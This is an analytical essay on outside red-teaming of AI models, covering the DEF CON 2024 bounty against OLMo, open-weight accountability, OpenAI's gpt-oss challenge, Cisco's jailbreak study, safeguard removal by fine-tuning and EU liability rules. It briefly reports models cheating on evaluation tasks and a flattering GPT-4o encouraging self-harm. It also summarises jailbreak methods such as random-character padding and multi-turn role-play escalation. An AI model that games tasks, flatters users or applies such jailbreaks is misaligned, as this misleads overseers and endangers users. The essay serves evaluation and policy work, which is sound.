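The second Generative Red Team, at DEF CON in August 2024, had a procedure for responding to testers' findings, which most outside testing lacks. Participants attacked a single open model, OLMo, and wrote flaw reports. People from the developer's side read the reports during the event and decided whether each one justified changing the model card. If it did, the tester received a bounty.

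The organisers wanted to practise reporting flaws as well as attacking the model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that the only way to publicly disclose a flaw in a small start-up's model was to post about it on Twitter (Goldman, 2024, *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*).

### Why Ai2 offered its model

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The organisers were looking for a "smallish open source" model, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. They could have downloaded OLMo without asking, but Ai2's participation gave them access to people with the authority to change the model card.

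Ai2 gives away OLMo along with its training data and code, so unlike a company that sells access to its model, it had no subscriptions to lose if testers published OLMo's failures. It could also use those failures in its research. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), published the day before the contest opened, lists discovering new kinds of failure and expanding safety tests among the institute's research aims.

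Ai2 also wanted to challenge how developers of closed models handle jailbreaks, and a public bounty let it demonstrate an alternative. It complained that these developers accept jailbreaks from researchers without documenting what they do with them, and that the resulting fixes "act like band-aids". Ai2's partner was the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. The two had announced in UL Research Institutes' *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches* that they would work towards independent assessment before release.

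A non-profit still needs a good reputation to attract funders and staff. Ai2 lists the DEF CON test on its press page alongside its chief executive's conference appearances. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million for work on fully open AI. There is no evidence that DEF CON influenced the award, but funders who pay for openness are an obvious audience for a public test. Ai2's motives may also be becoming more like a commercial developer's, since GeekWire reported that Ai2 was presenting Olmo 3, a later version, as suitable for commercial applications.

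### A model card that testers could prove wrong

DSRI and Ai2 first had to write a model card specific enough for the model's behaviour to violate it. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explain in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that developers usually list benchmark scores without stating what the model is for. If a flaw is behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, no behaviour can count as a flaw when the developer hasn't stated an intent.

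The new card therefore included intended uses. Ai2 claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, with a separate filter called WildGuard to block harmful ones. WildGuard is a small language model trained to recognise harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals (*WildGuard*, 2024). The team deliberately overstated the card's claims and left out many details so that participants would have plenty to correct. At the opening session, the organisers jokingly told the hackers that they would find no flaws.

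To prove a claim wrong, testers had to identify a category of requests and show that the model failed on it more often than the card implied. One bad answer was not enough. If a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs only about 100 tries to find a failure, which teaches the developer nothing new. McGregor and colleagues add that a widely used model with that success rate could still produce billions of toxic answers. Reporting each one separately would be pointless if they shared a cause.

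The number of examples matters. Suppose a developer claims in a model card that the model refuses 90 per cent of malicious requests. Even if the claim is true, a tester who tries one such request has a one in ten chance of getting an answer. The chance of getting at least six answers to 20 different requests is only about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least 30 answers to 100 requests is less than one in a million. Sending the same request 100 times gives much weaker evidence, because it tests how the model handles that request rather than the whole category.

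### From a prompt to a decision

Most testers worked through a website called Crucible, built by the security start-up Dreadnode. Others used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running tests automatically. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so a tester could not claim a high failure rate by hiding attempts in which OLMo behaved well. Testers submitted their reports to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, where they and the judges could exchange comments.

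The judging panel came from Ai2 and DSRI. It graded each report on three questions, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out.

| Criterion | Question for the judges | Grade the tester wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the behaviour violate the model card and justify changing the card or the model? | Violation |
| Consistency | Do published tests already cover this behaviour? | Unknown, meaning outside the existing tests |
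| Evidence | Did the tester choose sound examples, and do the statistics support the claim? | Adequate and sound |

A tester could still challenge a published test result, but the panel required stronger proof. To save time, the judges made the quickest checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. The judges returned most reports to the testers at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. Most often, the tester had produced another example of a known failure instead of showing a systematic problem.

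Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, wrote the report that won the prize for best single submission. He started with a jailbreak, but realised after talking to an organiser that the target was the model card. He noticed that the card did not rule out legal advice. Remembering a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research, he asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist. In one case, OLMo gave a bill number for an imaginary Nevada law and described its contents.

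Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts, with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more, most of them about other invented legal documents, and the panel accepted the report.

A tester who disagreed with the panel could appeal to the organisers, who had arranged for independent experts to help settle disputes. Less formally, volunteers took the testers' side in discussions with the judges, and testers could argue their own case at the judging table. Dustin Farley, the contest's top earner, describes defending an unclear report this way in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. He received $50 for the report. Another of his reports failed because time ran out before he had compiled the statistics. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, a participant recalls that the judges postponed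 part of his submission until after the event.

On the second day the organisers began requiring reports in English, because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule was understandable with so little time, but Singapore's challenges later showed that some flaws appear mainly in languages other than English. The rule probably kept similar flaws in OLMo out of the results.

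### What $37 a report paid for

According to *To Err is AI*, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 per submitted report. The average accepted report cost more, because the panel rejected many of the 200. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, shared among 48 people. About one participant in ten earned anything, and Farley's $2,350 was nearly a third of the money on either figure.

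The $37 also excludes most of the work. CSET observed that a team of judges read every report by hand and worked through the weekend. Dreadnode kept the servers running, Bugcrowd's staff were on call, and Google supplied laptops. The real staff costs are not public, but if ten judges had each worked 20 hours at $60 an hour, their time alone would have cost $12,000, or $60 per report. Even under this modest assumption, judging would have cost more than the bounties.

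The panel changed the payments after half a day. It raised the bounty for a report that required a change to the model card from $50 to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that violated the card. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that the judges then went back over every report received so far and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. After that, single jailbreaks did not earn $50, but a tester could still earn $500 by showing that a jailbreak exposed a general weakness.

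The judges had found that testers could mass-produce jailbreaks. Farley later showed that adding random characters to malicious requests lowered OLMo's refusal rate from a nominal 90 per cent to between 66 and 72 per cent, so roughly one in three would succeed. If Ai2 had paid $50 for each success, 200 of them would have used up the prize pool on a single finding.

The $50 bounties bought weak evidence, but they still seem to have been worth offering, because they kept Farley in the contest long enough to learn to produce strong evidence. He had to ask the judges what a model card was. He earned several $50 bounties on the first day, and the change in the rules frustrated him. But he stayed up until three in the morning running 20 prompts 25 times each, and the judges then asked for more data. After revising his submission, he won his first $500 bounty. He finished with two $500 bounties,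 seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for his body of work. *To Err is AI* concludes that he would not have persisted without the early payments.

### What the testing changed

Shea-Blymyer's report led the panel to add a warning to the model card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and that its answers were no substitute for a qualified professional's. Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in separate guidelines, but the participants had not seen them. The report had therefore identified a disclaimer missing from the model card as well as a problem with the model. A downstream developer who read only the original card could have concluded that OLMo was suitable for a legal help service.

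Farley's random-character finding also went into the card, with the lower refusal rates. This was probably more useful to downstream developers than a general warning, because they could see that a simple change to malicious requests roughly tripled the failure rate and decide whether they needed another safeguard.

While investigating reports, the judges themselves discovered that when WildGuard flagged a request as harmful, the software sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. They had expected the system to return a fixed refusal.

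In a hypothetical test, WildGuard catches 90 of 100 harmful requests. With a fixed refusal, only the 10 missed requests can get an answer. If OLMo ignores the instruction for one in ten of the requests WildGuard catches, another nine get through, for a total of 19. A tester would see nearly twice as many failures, even though WildGuard detected the same number of harmful requests.

The participants did not know about this arrangement. Most of them tested the claim that the system filtered out harmful content, so many of their reports partly measured how the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo and can't be used to estimate how well WildGuard detects harmful requests. The problem also shows why it helps to have the developer's staff present. Testers could see that harmful requests were getting through, but they had no way to discover that a setting was partly responsible.

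### Judging a developer by its own claims

Using the model card as the standard made some disputes easier to settle. At DEF CON 2023, judges disagreed about whether a particular answer was harmful. In 2024, a tester could quote a claim from the card and present evidence against it. The judges still had to decide what counted as harmful, especially when an answer might be illegal in one country and acceptable in another.

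The weakness of this standard is that the developer writes it. In CSET's example, the developer promises in the card that the model will refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about minority groups. If testers show that the true figure is 90 per cent, the developer can improve the model or change the number in the card. Either would remove the flaw under the contest's definition, but only improving the model would make it safer. A developer could also promise so little that no one could prove it wrong, just as a vague safety framework would make an Illinois audit easy to pass. Ai2 instead promised enough for testers to prove it wrong, which suited a contest designed to find omissions.

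*To Err is AI* discusses an alternative in which the developer lists the uses it has evidence for and treats all others as unsupported. OLMo's original card instead endorsed every common use, and the panel removed legal advice only after someone had shown that it was hazardous. A list of supported uses would put more of the burden of proof on the developer, but it could also help a developer deny responsibility for harm from uses it knew were common. According to the paper, the best solution will probably combine both approaches.

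The judges were not independent of the developer either. DSRI was a separate organisation, but it had helped write the card and was Ai2's research partner. Four of the eight people who wrote the WildGuard paper also co-wrote *To Err is AI*, the main account of the contest. Judges with such ties might be tempted to reject embarrassing reports, but this panel seems to have resisted, since it raised the bounties, reconsidered earlier reports in the testers' favour and published the problem with its own filter. But Ai2 was risking only a small prize pool and some embarrassment. A developer with billions of dollars in sales at stake might judge less generously, so a commercial version of the contest would need a stronger appeals body.

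The remedy was impressively quick. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had promised a bounty for any report that changed the documentation, and the public can compare the model card before and after the event. Most developers don't show as clearly how they responded to findings. But the new wording did not stop OLMo from giving legal advice, and Ai2 couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

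*To Err is AI* argues that the warning made responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who had submitted invented case law. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer using a chatbot built on OLMo may never see OLMo's model card and depends on the downstream developer to pass on the warning.

Sven Cattell, who helped to organise both contests, drew a harsher conclusion in the *Almanack*: "Public red teaming an AI model is not possible". He argued that developers' documentation is too fragmented and their tests too limited to establish what a model should do. He wanted permanent disclosure programmes that would let outsiders correct the tests as well as the models. But he thought the hackers at DEF CON 2024 had written better tests than the existing ones for some security topics. AI Village later acknowledged that the organisers had wrongly assumed the tests behind OLMo's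 card were accurate. A model could match its card and still be unsafe if those tests had missed a problem.

### Whether later OLMo models used the findings

*To Err is AI* said that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports. Ai2 says it has since released OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and, in March 2026, Olmo Hybrid. There is little public evidence that the DEF CON findings shaped these models.

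The new warnings do not appear in the risk section of a later model card. *Text Generation*, a copy of the card for one version of Olmo 3, has only a short, general section on risks, which warns that users can easily get harmful content from the model and that they should verify facts. The section does not mention legal advice or give the refusal rates that Farley's report had added. The card refers readers to Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines, which already disclaimed legal advice before DEF CON, so on this point it gives readers roughly the same information as OLMo's documentation did before the contest.

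Ai2 may have used the attacks in training without mentioning it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes safety tests on published benchmarks, with WildGuard grading the answers. Good scores would not show that Ai2 had dealt with the DEF CON reports. They would also depend on WildGuard's accuracy, although WildGuard may still detect a harmful answer when it misses the disguised request that led to it.

Because the models are open, outsiders could run Farley's random-character test on both the 2024 system and Olmo 3, with the same filter and settings, and compare the refusal rates. If the new model still refused only about 70 per cent of the altered requests, Ai2 had probably not fixed that weakness. A higher rate would be good for users but harder to interpret, since other changes in training could also explain it.

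A more visible successor to the contest is FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws. Three of the people who wrote *To Err is AI* also worked on it. For the paper *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI requires answers to six questions, then asks for other details depending on the kind of flaw. Red-teamers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

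This addresses a complaint from DEF CON, where Farley and others struggled to work out what a good report should contain. It could also reduce confusion about what they were testing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the tester accessed it, yet most existing forms collect only the model's name. But a tester can't report a setting that the developer hasn't disclosed, so even with a better form, the panel would have had to discover for itself that WildGuard was only prompting OLMo to refuse.

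## What open weights change about testing and repair

After DEF CON, Ai2 could correct OLMo's model card but not the copies of OLMo on other people's computers. Every developer of an open-weight model faces this limit once people have downloaded the weights. Researchers disagree about whether publishing weights makes a developer easier or harder to hold to account.

### The case that openness makes developers more accountable

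Someone who has a model's weights can test it without an account that the developer could ban and without signing a contract that restricts what they publish. The developer also can't choose who tests the model, give them a better-behaved version, or redact the evidence.

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same. Developers change and retire closed models, so a sceptic who repeats a test a year later may be testing a different system. With an open model, the sceptic can send the same prompts to the same parameters and check the first tester's result.

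Researchers can also look inside the model. Durner reports that Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who entered OpenAI's 2025 challenge for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, analysed the model's internal activity to explain why their attack worked. With only a chat window, they could have shown that the attack worked, but not why. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

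Finally, users don't have to wait for the developer to fix a flaw. A company whose copy of the model gives dangerous advice can retrain it, add a filter or switch to a version that someone else has corrected. Anyone can also test the model and disprove false claims the developer makes about it.

### The case that it makes them less accountable

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

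People who run an open model themselves can also switch off its filters or retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot stop them by closing an account. According to Casper and colleagues, there are already thousands of open text models altered to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Good test results for the original model are weak evidence that these versions are safe. It is also hard to work out who introduced a harmful behaviour when several downstream developers have each changed a model and passed it on.

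Nobody has a full list of the copies, either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants an American alternative to these models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Casper and colleagues describe the same tracking problem for open models from any country. On this view, a developer is accountable only if it can act on what testers find, and it loses that ability when it publishes the weights.

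The two sides mostly agree on the facts, and each is right about a different kind of flaw, depending on whether the person running the copy wants it fixed. A law firm whose model invents statutes will want a corrected version, so openness helps by exposing the flaw and allowing a local repair. Someone who downloaded a model to write malware doesn't want to install better safeguards, so openness allows plenty of testing for flaws of that kind but offers little remedy.

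### One flaw in two models

Ye and Jasmine C.'s attack on gpt-oss-20b also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. Testing for and repairing a flaw like this can be very different in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The tester tells the developer, and may need a safe harbour to avoid a ban | The tester has no account to lose, but must also reach hosting companies and downstream developers, many of them unknown |
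| Confirmation | Only the developer knows exactly which version, filters and instructions produced the answer | Anyone can repeat the attack on the original weights; each altered version needs its own test |
| Repair | A filter, new instructions or further training | A new version of the weights, or advice on adding a filter; users can also make their own repairs |
| Reach of the repair | Everyone who uses the model through the repaired servers | Only people who replace or repair their copy, and customers of hosts that do |
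| Retest | Outsiders try the attack again without seeing what changed | Outsiders can compare the old and new versions directly |

Commercial hosting makes it somewhat easier to get repairs to people who use open models. Many of them use a model through a hosting company, and if the host installs the new version, all its customers get the repair at once.

Organisations that run their own copies will be slower to replace a faulty model. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each month a tenth of those still using the faulty version replace it. After three months 7,290 still have the flaw, and after a year 2,824 do. Downstream developers that have retrained the model may be slower still, because they would have to repeat their work on the new version and test it again.

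### Publishing a flaw while old copies remain in use

If the developer of a closed model finishes its repair within the usual 90 days of confidentiality, publication puts few users at risk. In the example above, however, publication after 90 days would expose 7,290 organisations. Waiting a year would cut the number to 2,824, but secrecy might slow the replacements, since a company has little reason to replace a model that seems to work. Publishing a warning would give companies a reason to act, but it would also alert attackers.

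One compromise is to tell the large hosts first, then publicly disclose the affected versions, the type of failure and a safeguard that helps, but withhold the working attack. Withholding it protects users less than it would for a closed model, because attackers also have the weights. Once they know roughly what to look for, they can search for the attack on their own computers, where no developer will notice.

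A new jailbreak gives little extra to someone who has a model's weights, because that person can already remove the model's refusals altogether. It endangers downstream developers who have built a chatbot on the model, because the chatbot's users can type prompts but can't alter the weights. A jailbreak that also works on a closed model should be kept private for longer, at least until that model's developer has finished its repair.

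### Testing without the developer's consent

METR has tested several Chinese models without their developers' involvement. In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR explained that it had no affiliation with DeepSeek and had used a copy of the model hosted by another company. On its public list of evaluations, METR marks this report and two others "No company involvement".

The largest of the three, from June 2025, covered four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model tried 131 tasks eight times, for 1,048 runs per model. METR estimated that the best, DeepSeek-R1-0528, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 31 minutes, with a plausible range of 13 to 64 minutes. The equivalent estimate for OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier, was about 92 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models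 of late 2024. METR also counted 15 attempts by R1-0528 to cheat on the tasks, and DeepSeek had no contract that would have let it remove this finding from the report.

Working without the developer probably made METR's results less accurate. METR spent only about one working day per model finding a set-up that brought out the model's abilities, and an unreliable connection limited its work on one Qwen model. A developer's engineers could have helped with both. METR may therefore have underestimated the models, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

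The US government has tested DeepSeek's models too. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, so the department responsible for the tests could use a bad result politically.

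CAISI's later reports are less one-sided. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make it hard to blame the gap on selective testing by CAISI, though DeepSeek can't repeat the whole comparison because some of the benchmarks are private.

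CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a tester working alone can miss how a model behaves in its developer's own service. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, but it tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers had added. The comparison is right for a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, and CAISI accepts that tests there might give different results.

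Tests done without the developer's consent also have to wait until after release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. CAISI tests closed American models before release only because their developers have agreed to it. If an open-weight developer doesn't take part, outsiders can still test its model, but only once a repair can no longer reach every copy.

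### OpenAI's challenge for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI arranged some outside scrutiny before it released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it acknowledged that after release it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI had deliberately retrained a version of the larger model to be dangerous, and it concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in biology and computer attacks. It also found that other open models already came close to the retrained version on most of the biology tests.

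METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers of this work, noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". The company told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results along with threats and safeguards. Without clear public criteria, open weights are less useful for outside testing. A well-equipped outsider could download gpt-oss-120b and repeat the retraining, but couldn't tell whether the result counted as "High".

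The public challenge began on the day of the release, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so its findings could not change the weights people were downloading. It covered the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which runs on many laptops. Under the rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), teams had until 26 August to submit up to five previously unreported flaws, with prompts, outputs and a written account of their methods. They could inspect the weights but not retrain or alter them. This restriction kept the entries comparable, but it meant the challenge did not test what happens when users modify the weights, the danger that most distinguishes open models from closed ones.

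Judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, number of people affected, novelty, reproducibility and how much others could learn from the method. Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, and the others included staff of Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The ten winners received $50,000 each.

MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a German research centre whose team did well, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams. The $500,000 in prizes averaged roughly $830 for each of about 600 submissions, compared with $37 at DEF CON 2024, but a team had less than a 2 per cent chance of winning anything. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, was among the winners and used the award to promote its product. Fifteen of the prize-winning and commended teams presented their work at an online workshop on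 7 October.

Entrants kept their findings private only until the deadline. This kept rival teams from copying them, but it gave users at most three weeks before the attacks could become public. The short delay is easier to defend for an open model than for a closed one, because OpenAI couldn't have repaired existing copies even with more time, and downstream developers needed the details to protect their own products. This defense is weaker for the attack that also worked on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI could repair.

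After the challenge, OpenAI could still revise the model card, publish a filter, release a corrected version or use the attacks to test later models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) praised the company for inviting outsiders but objected that nobody could tell how it would act on their findings. She asked for a public report on which risks it chose to address and whether anything changed. She also thought the demand for novel flaws drew attention away from known harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

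A month later, OpenAI took a different approach with a closed model. In its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), it invited experts to apply for a chance to find a single prompt that would defeat GPT-5's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI was still strengthening those safeguards, so a winning entry could lead to a repair for every user.

### Cisco's test of eight open models

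In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models. They first sent each model 1,024 separate malicious prompts. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, hold conversations with each model and adapt to its answers. These conversations averaged 5 to 10 exchanges and pursued 96 harmful goals using five strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

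| Model | Developer | Success of single prompts | Success of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% |

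On average, single prompts succeeded 13 per cent of the time and conversations 64 per cent. Chang and colleagues describe the difference as a two- to tenfold increase, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Even with the corrected range, a developer that reports only single-prompt results makes its model look much safer than it is.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities, with Google and OpenAI stressing safety and Meta leaving more of it to downstream developers. This explanation is uncertain because the Gemma model has only about 1 billion parameters, while the Llama model has 70 billion. Gemma may have resisted long conversations partly because it was too weak to follow them. It also did worse than four other models on single prompts.

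Cisco ran the tests with its own product, and the paper recommends buying security products of that kind. The numbers shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since the gpt-oss result for single prompts is roughly in line with OpenAI's own tests, but someone else should repeat them. That ought to be easy with open models, but it also requires the tester to publish the test, and Cisco's prompts came from a private database. The paper also gives a total of 499 conversations across all the models, or about a dozen for each model and strategy. That is too few to produce the 94.78 per cent success rate it reports for one of Mistral's models, so the rates must rest on some larger count.

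The study included no closed models, so it can't show that open ones are easier to jailbreak. Nor did it alter any weights.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of altering each of 21 open-weight models, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against alteration. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied. After its most damaging alteration, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general-knowledge test.

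Independent testing has been particularly useful here. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small update to the model's parameters. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

The most durable method so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on sensitive areas of biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker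 had suitable data and knew how to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had almost no effect on their performance on other tasks. The effect and the cost of reversing it both grew with model size, but reversing it cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. If the cost were a hundred times higher for much larger models, it would still be only about $8,000.

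Casper and colleagues note that a model trained on filtered data can still answer questions about a dangerous subject when a user supplies the relevant documents. Filtering also works better on whole fields of science than on tendencies such as toxicity. A newer approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. Developers can't promise that any of these methods will stop a determined attacker. But the methods can stop people with little skill or no access to the right data, which may make filtering worthwhile.

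The models that need such safeguards are also becoming more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks for practising cyberattacks.

### Why an open-weight developer would still take part

Declining outside testing protects an open-weight developer less than it protects a closed one, because METR, CAISI or Cisco can test the model anyway. A developer that cooperates can make sure testers use the right version and settings, and can respond to their findings before publication. But a developer can also leave outsiders to test the model at their own expense. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of hostile retraining before release.

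Early testing matters more for open models. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of damage a month and a tester finds it three months after release. If the model is closed and the developer repairs it at once, the damage totals $3 million. If the model is open and a tenth of the remaining faulty copies disappear each month after that, the damage in the first year is about $8.5 million. Catching the flaw before release would therefore prevent nearly three times as much damage for the open model as for the closed one. Most of that benefit would go to users and bystanders, though, so a developer that cares only about money may not pay for the test unless it is liable for the damage or its customers object.

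OpenAI had a further reason to pay for attacks on gpt-oss-20b. It had trained the model with techniques similar to those it used for its closed model o3, and at least one of the attacks also worked on o4-mini. The company could use such attacks to strengthen products it sells, even though it couldn't repair the copies of gpt-oss already in use. A developer that publishes the weights of all its models could use the attacks only to strengthen later versions.

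Releasing a model in stages would give outside testers a better chance to prevent harm. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During such a gap, a developer can invite attacks on the hosted model, fix what testers find and let them try again, before anyone has a copy that the developer can't correct. It could also give a few evaluators the weights under contract to test the effects of altering the model, which a contest on the hosted model would miss. The developer would lose about a month of downloads, and it would have to be willing to postpone the release if testers found something serious.

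## Who is legally answerable for flaws in an open-weight model

Several companies may have handled an open-weight model before a flaw in it hurts somebody. Which of them has to pay depends on where the victim lives, whether the developer was running a business, and what each company did with the model.

In an invented example, a developer called Alder publishes an open-weight model under a free licence in January 2027. In February a second company, Birch, retrains it on household advice and starts selling its version to other businesses. On 1 March an outside tester reports a flaw to Alder. The model warns people not to mix bleach with acid but often misses the danger when they use brand names. It failed on 14 of the tester's 20 prompts. Alder publishes the report and a corrected model on 15 April. In May a third company, Cedar, launches a paid home-care app built on Birch's version, which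 still has the flaw. In July a customer in Germany follows the app's advice on cleaning a shower, breathes chlorine gas and goes to hospital. Her losses come to €60,000.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | The flaw | Only when and how to report it | Nothing to the customer |
| Alder | The flaw, from 1 March | The model before release; afterwards, only new versions | Nothing, under its licence |
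| Birch | Nothing, unless it read Alder's notice | Its own version, including a switch to the corrected model | To Cedar, a model suited to household advice |
| Cedar | Nothing, unless it read Alder's notice | The app, through a filter, a different model or withdrawal | To the customer, sound cleaning advice |

Alder had the first chance to prevent the accident, and Cedar had the last. The customer would have little basis for a claim against the tester, who sold nothing and reported the flaw to the right company.

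### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Alder's, and for AI systems, such as Cedar's app. The "provider" of either is roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current rules for general-purpose models. Providers normally have to document training and testing for regulators, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that want to build on it. Neither duty applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. Alder would still have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with regulators, but this article would not require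 it to tell Birch about any limitation it found.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer that offers a model as a free download still loses the exemption under the Commission's guidelines if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, with a narrow exception for data collected for security. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

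The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of such models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Under the Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt these developers. Public weights help outsiders examine a dangerous model but don't make it less dangerous. Alder would probably keep the exemption if it trained its model with 3 × 10^24 operations, but with ten times as many, it would be legally required to red-team the model.

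According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Birch would take on a provider's duties only if its retraining used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The original took 3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is 10^24. Retraining on household advice might take 10^21, a thousandth of the threshold. Even above the threshold, Birch's duties would cover only its own changes. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, because people can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing.

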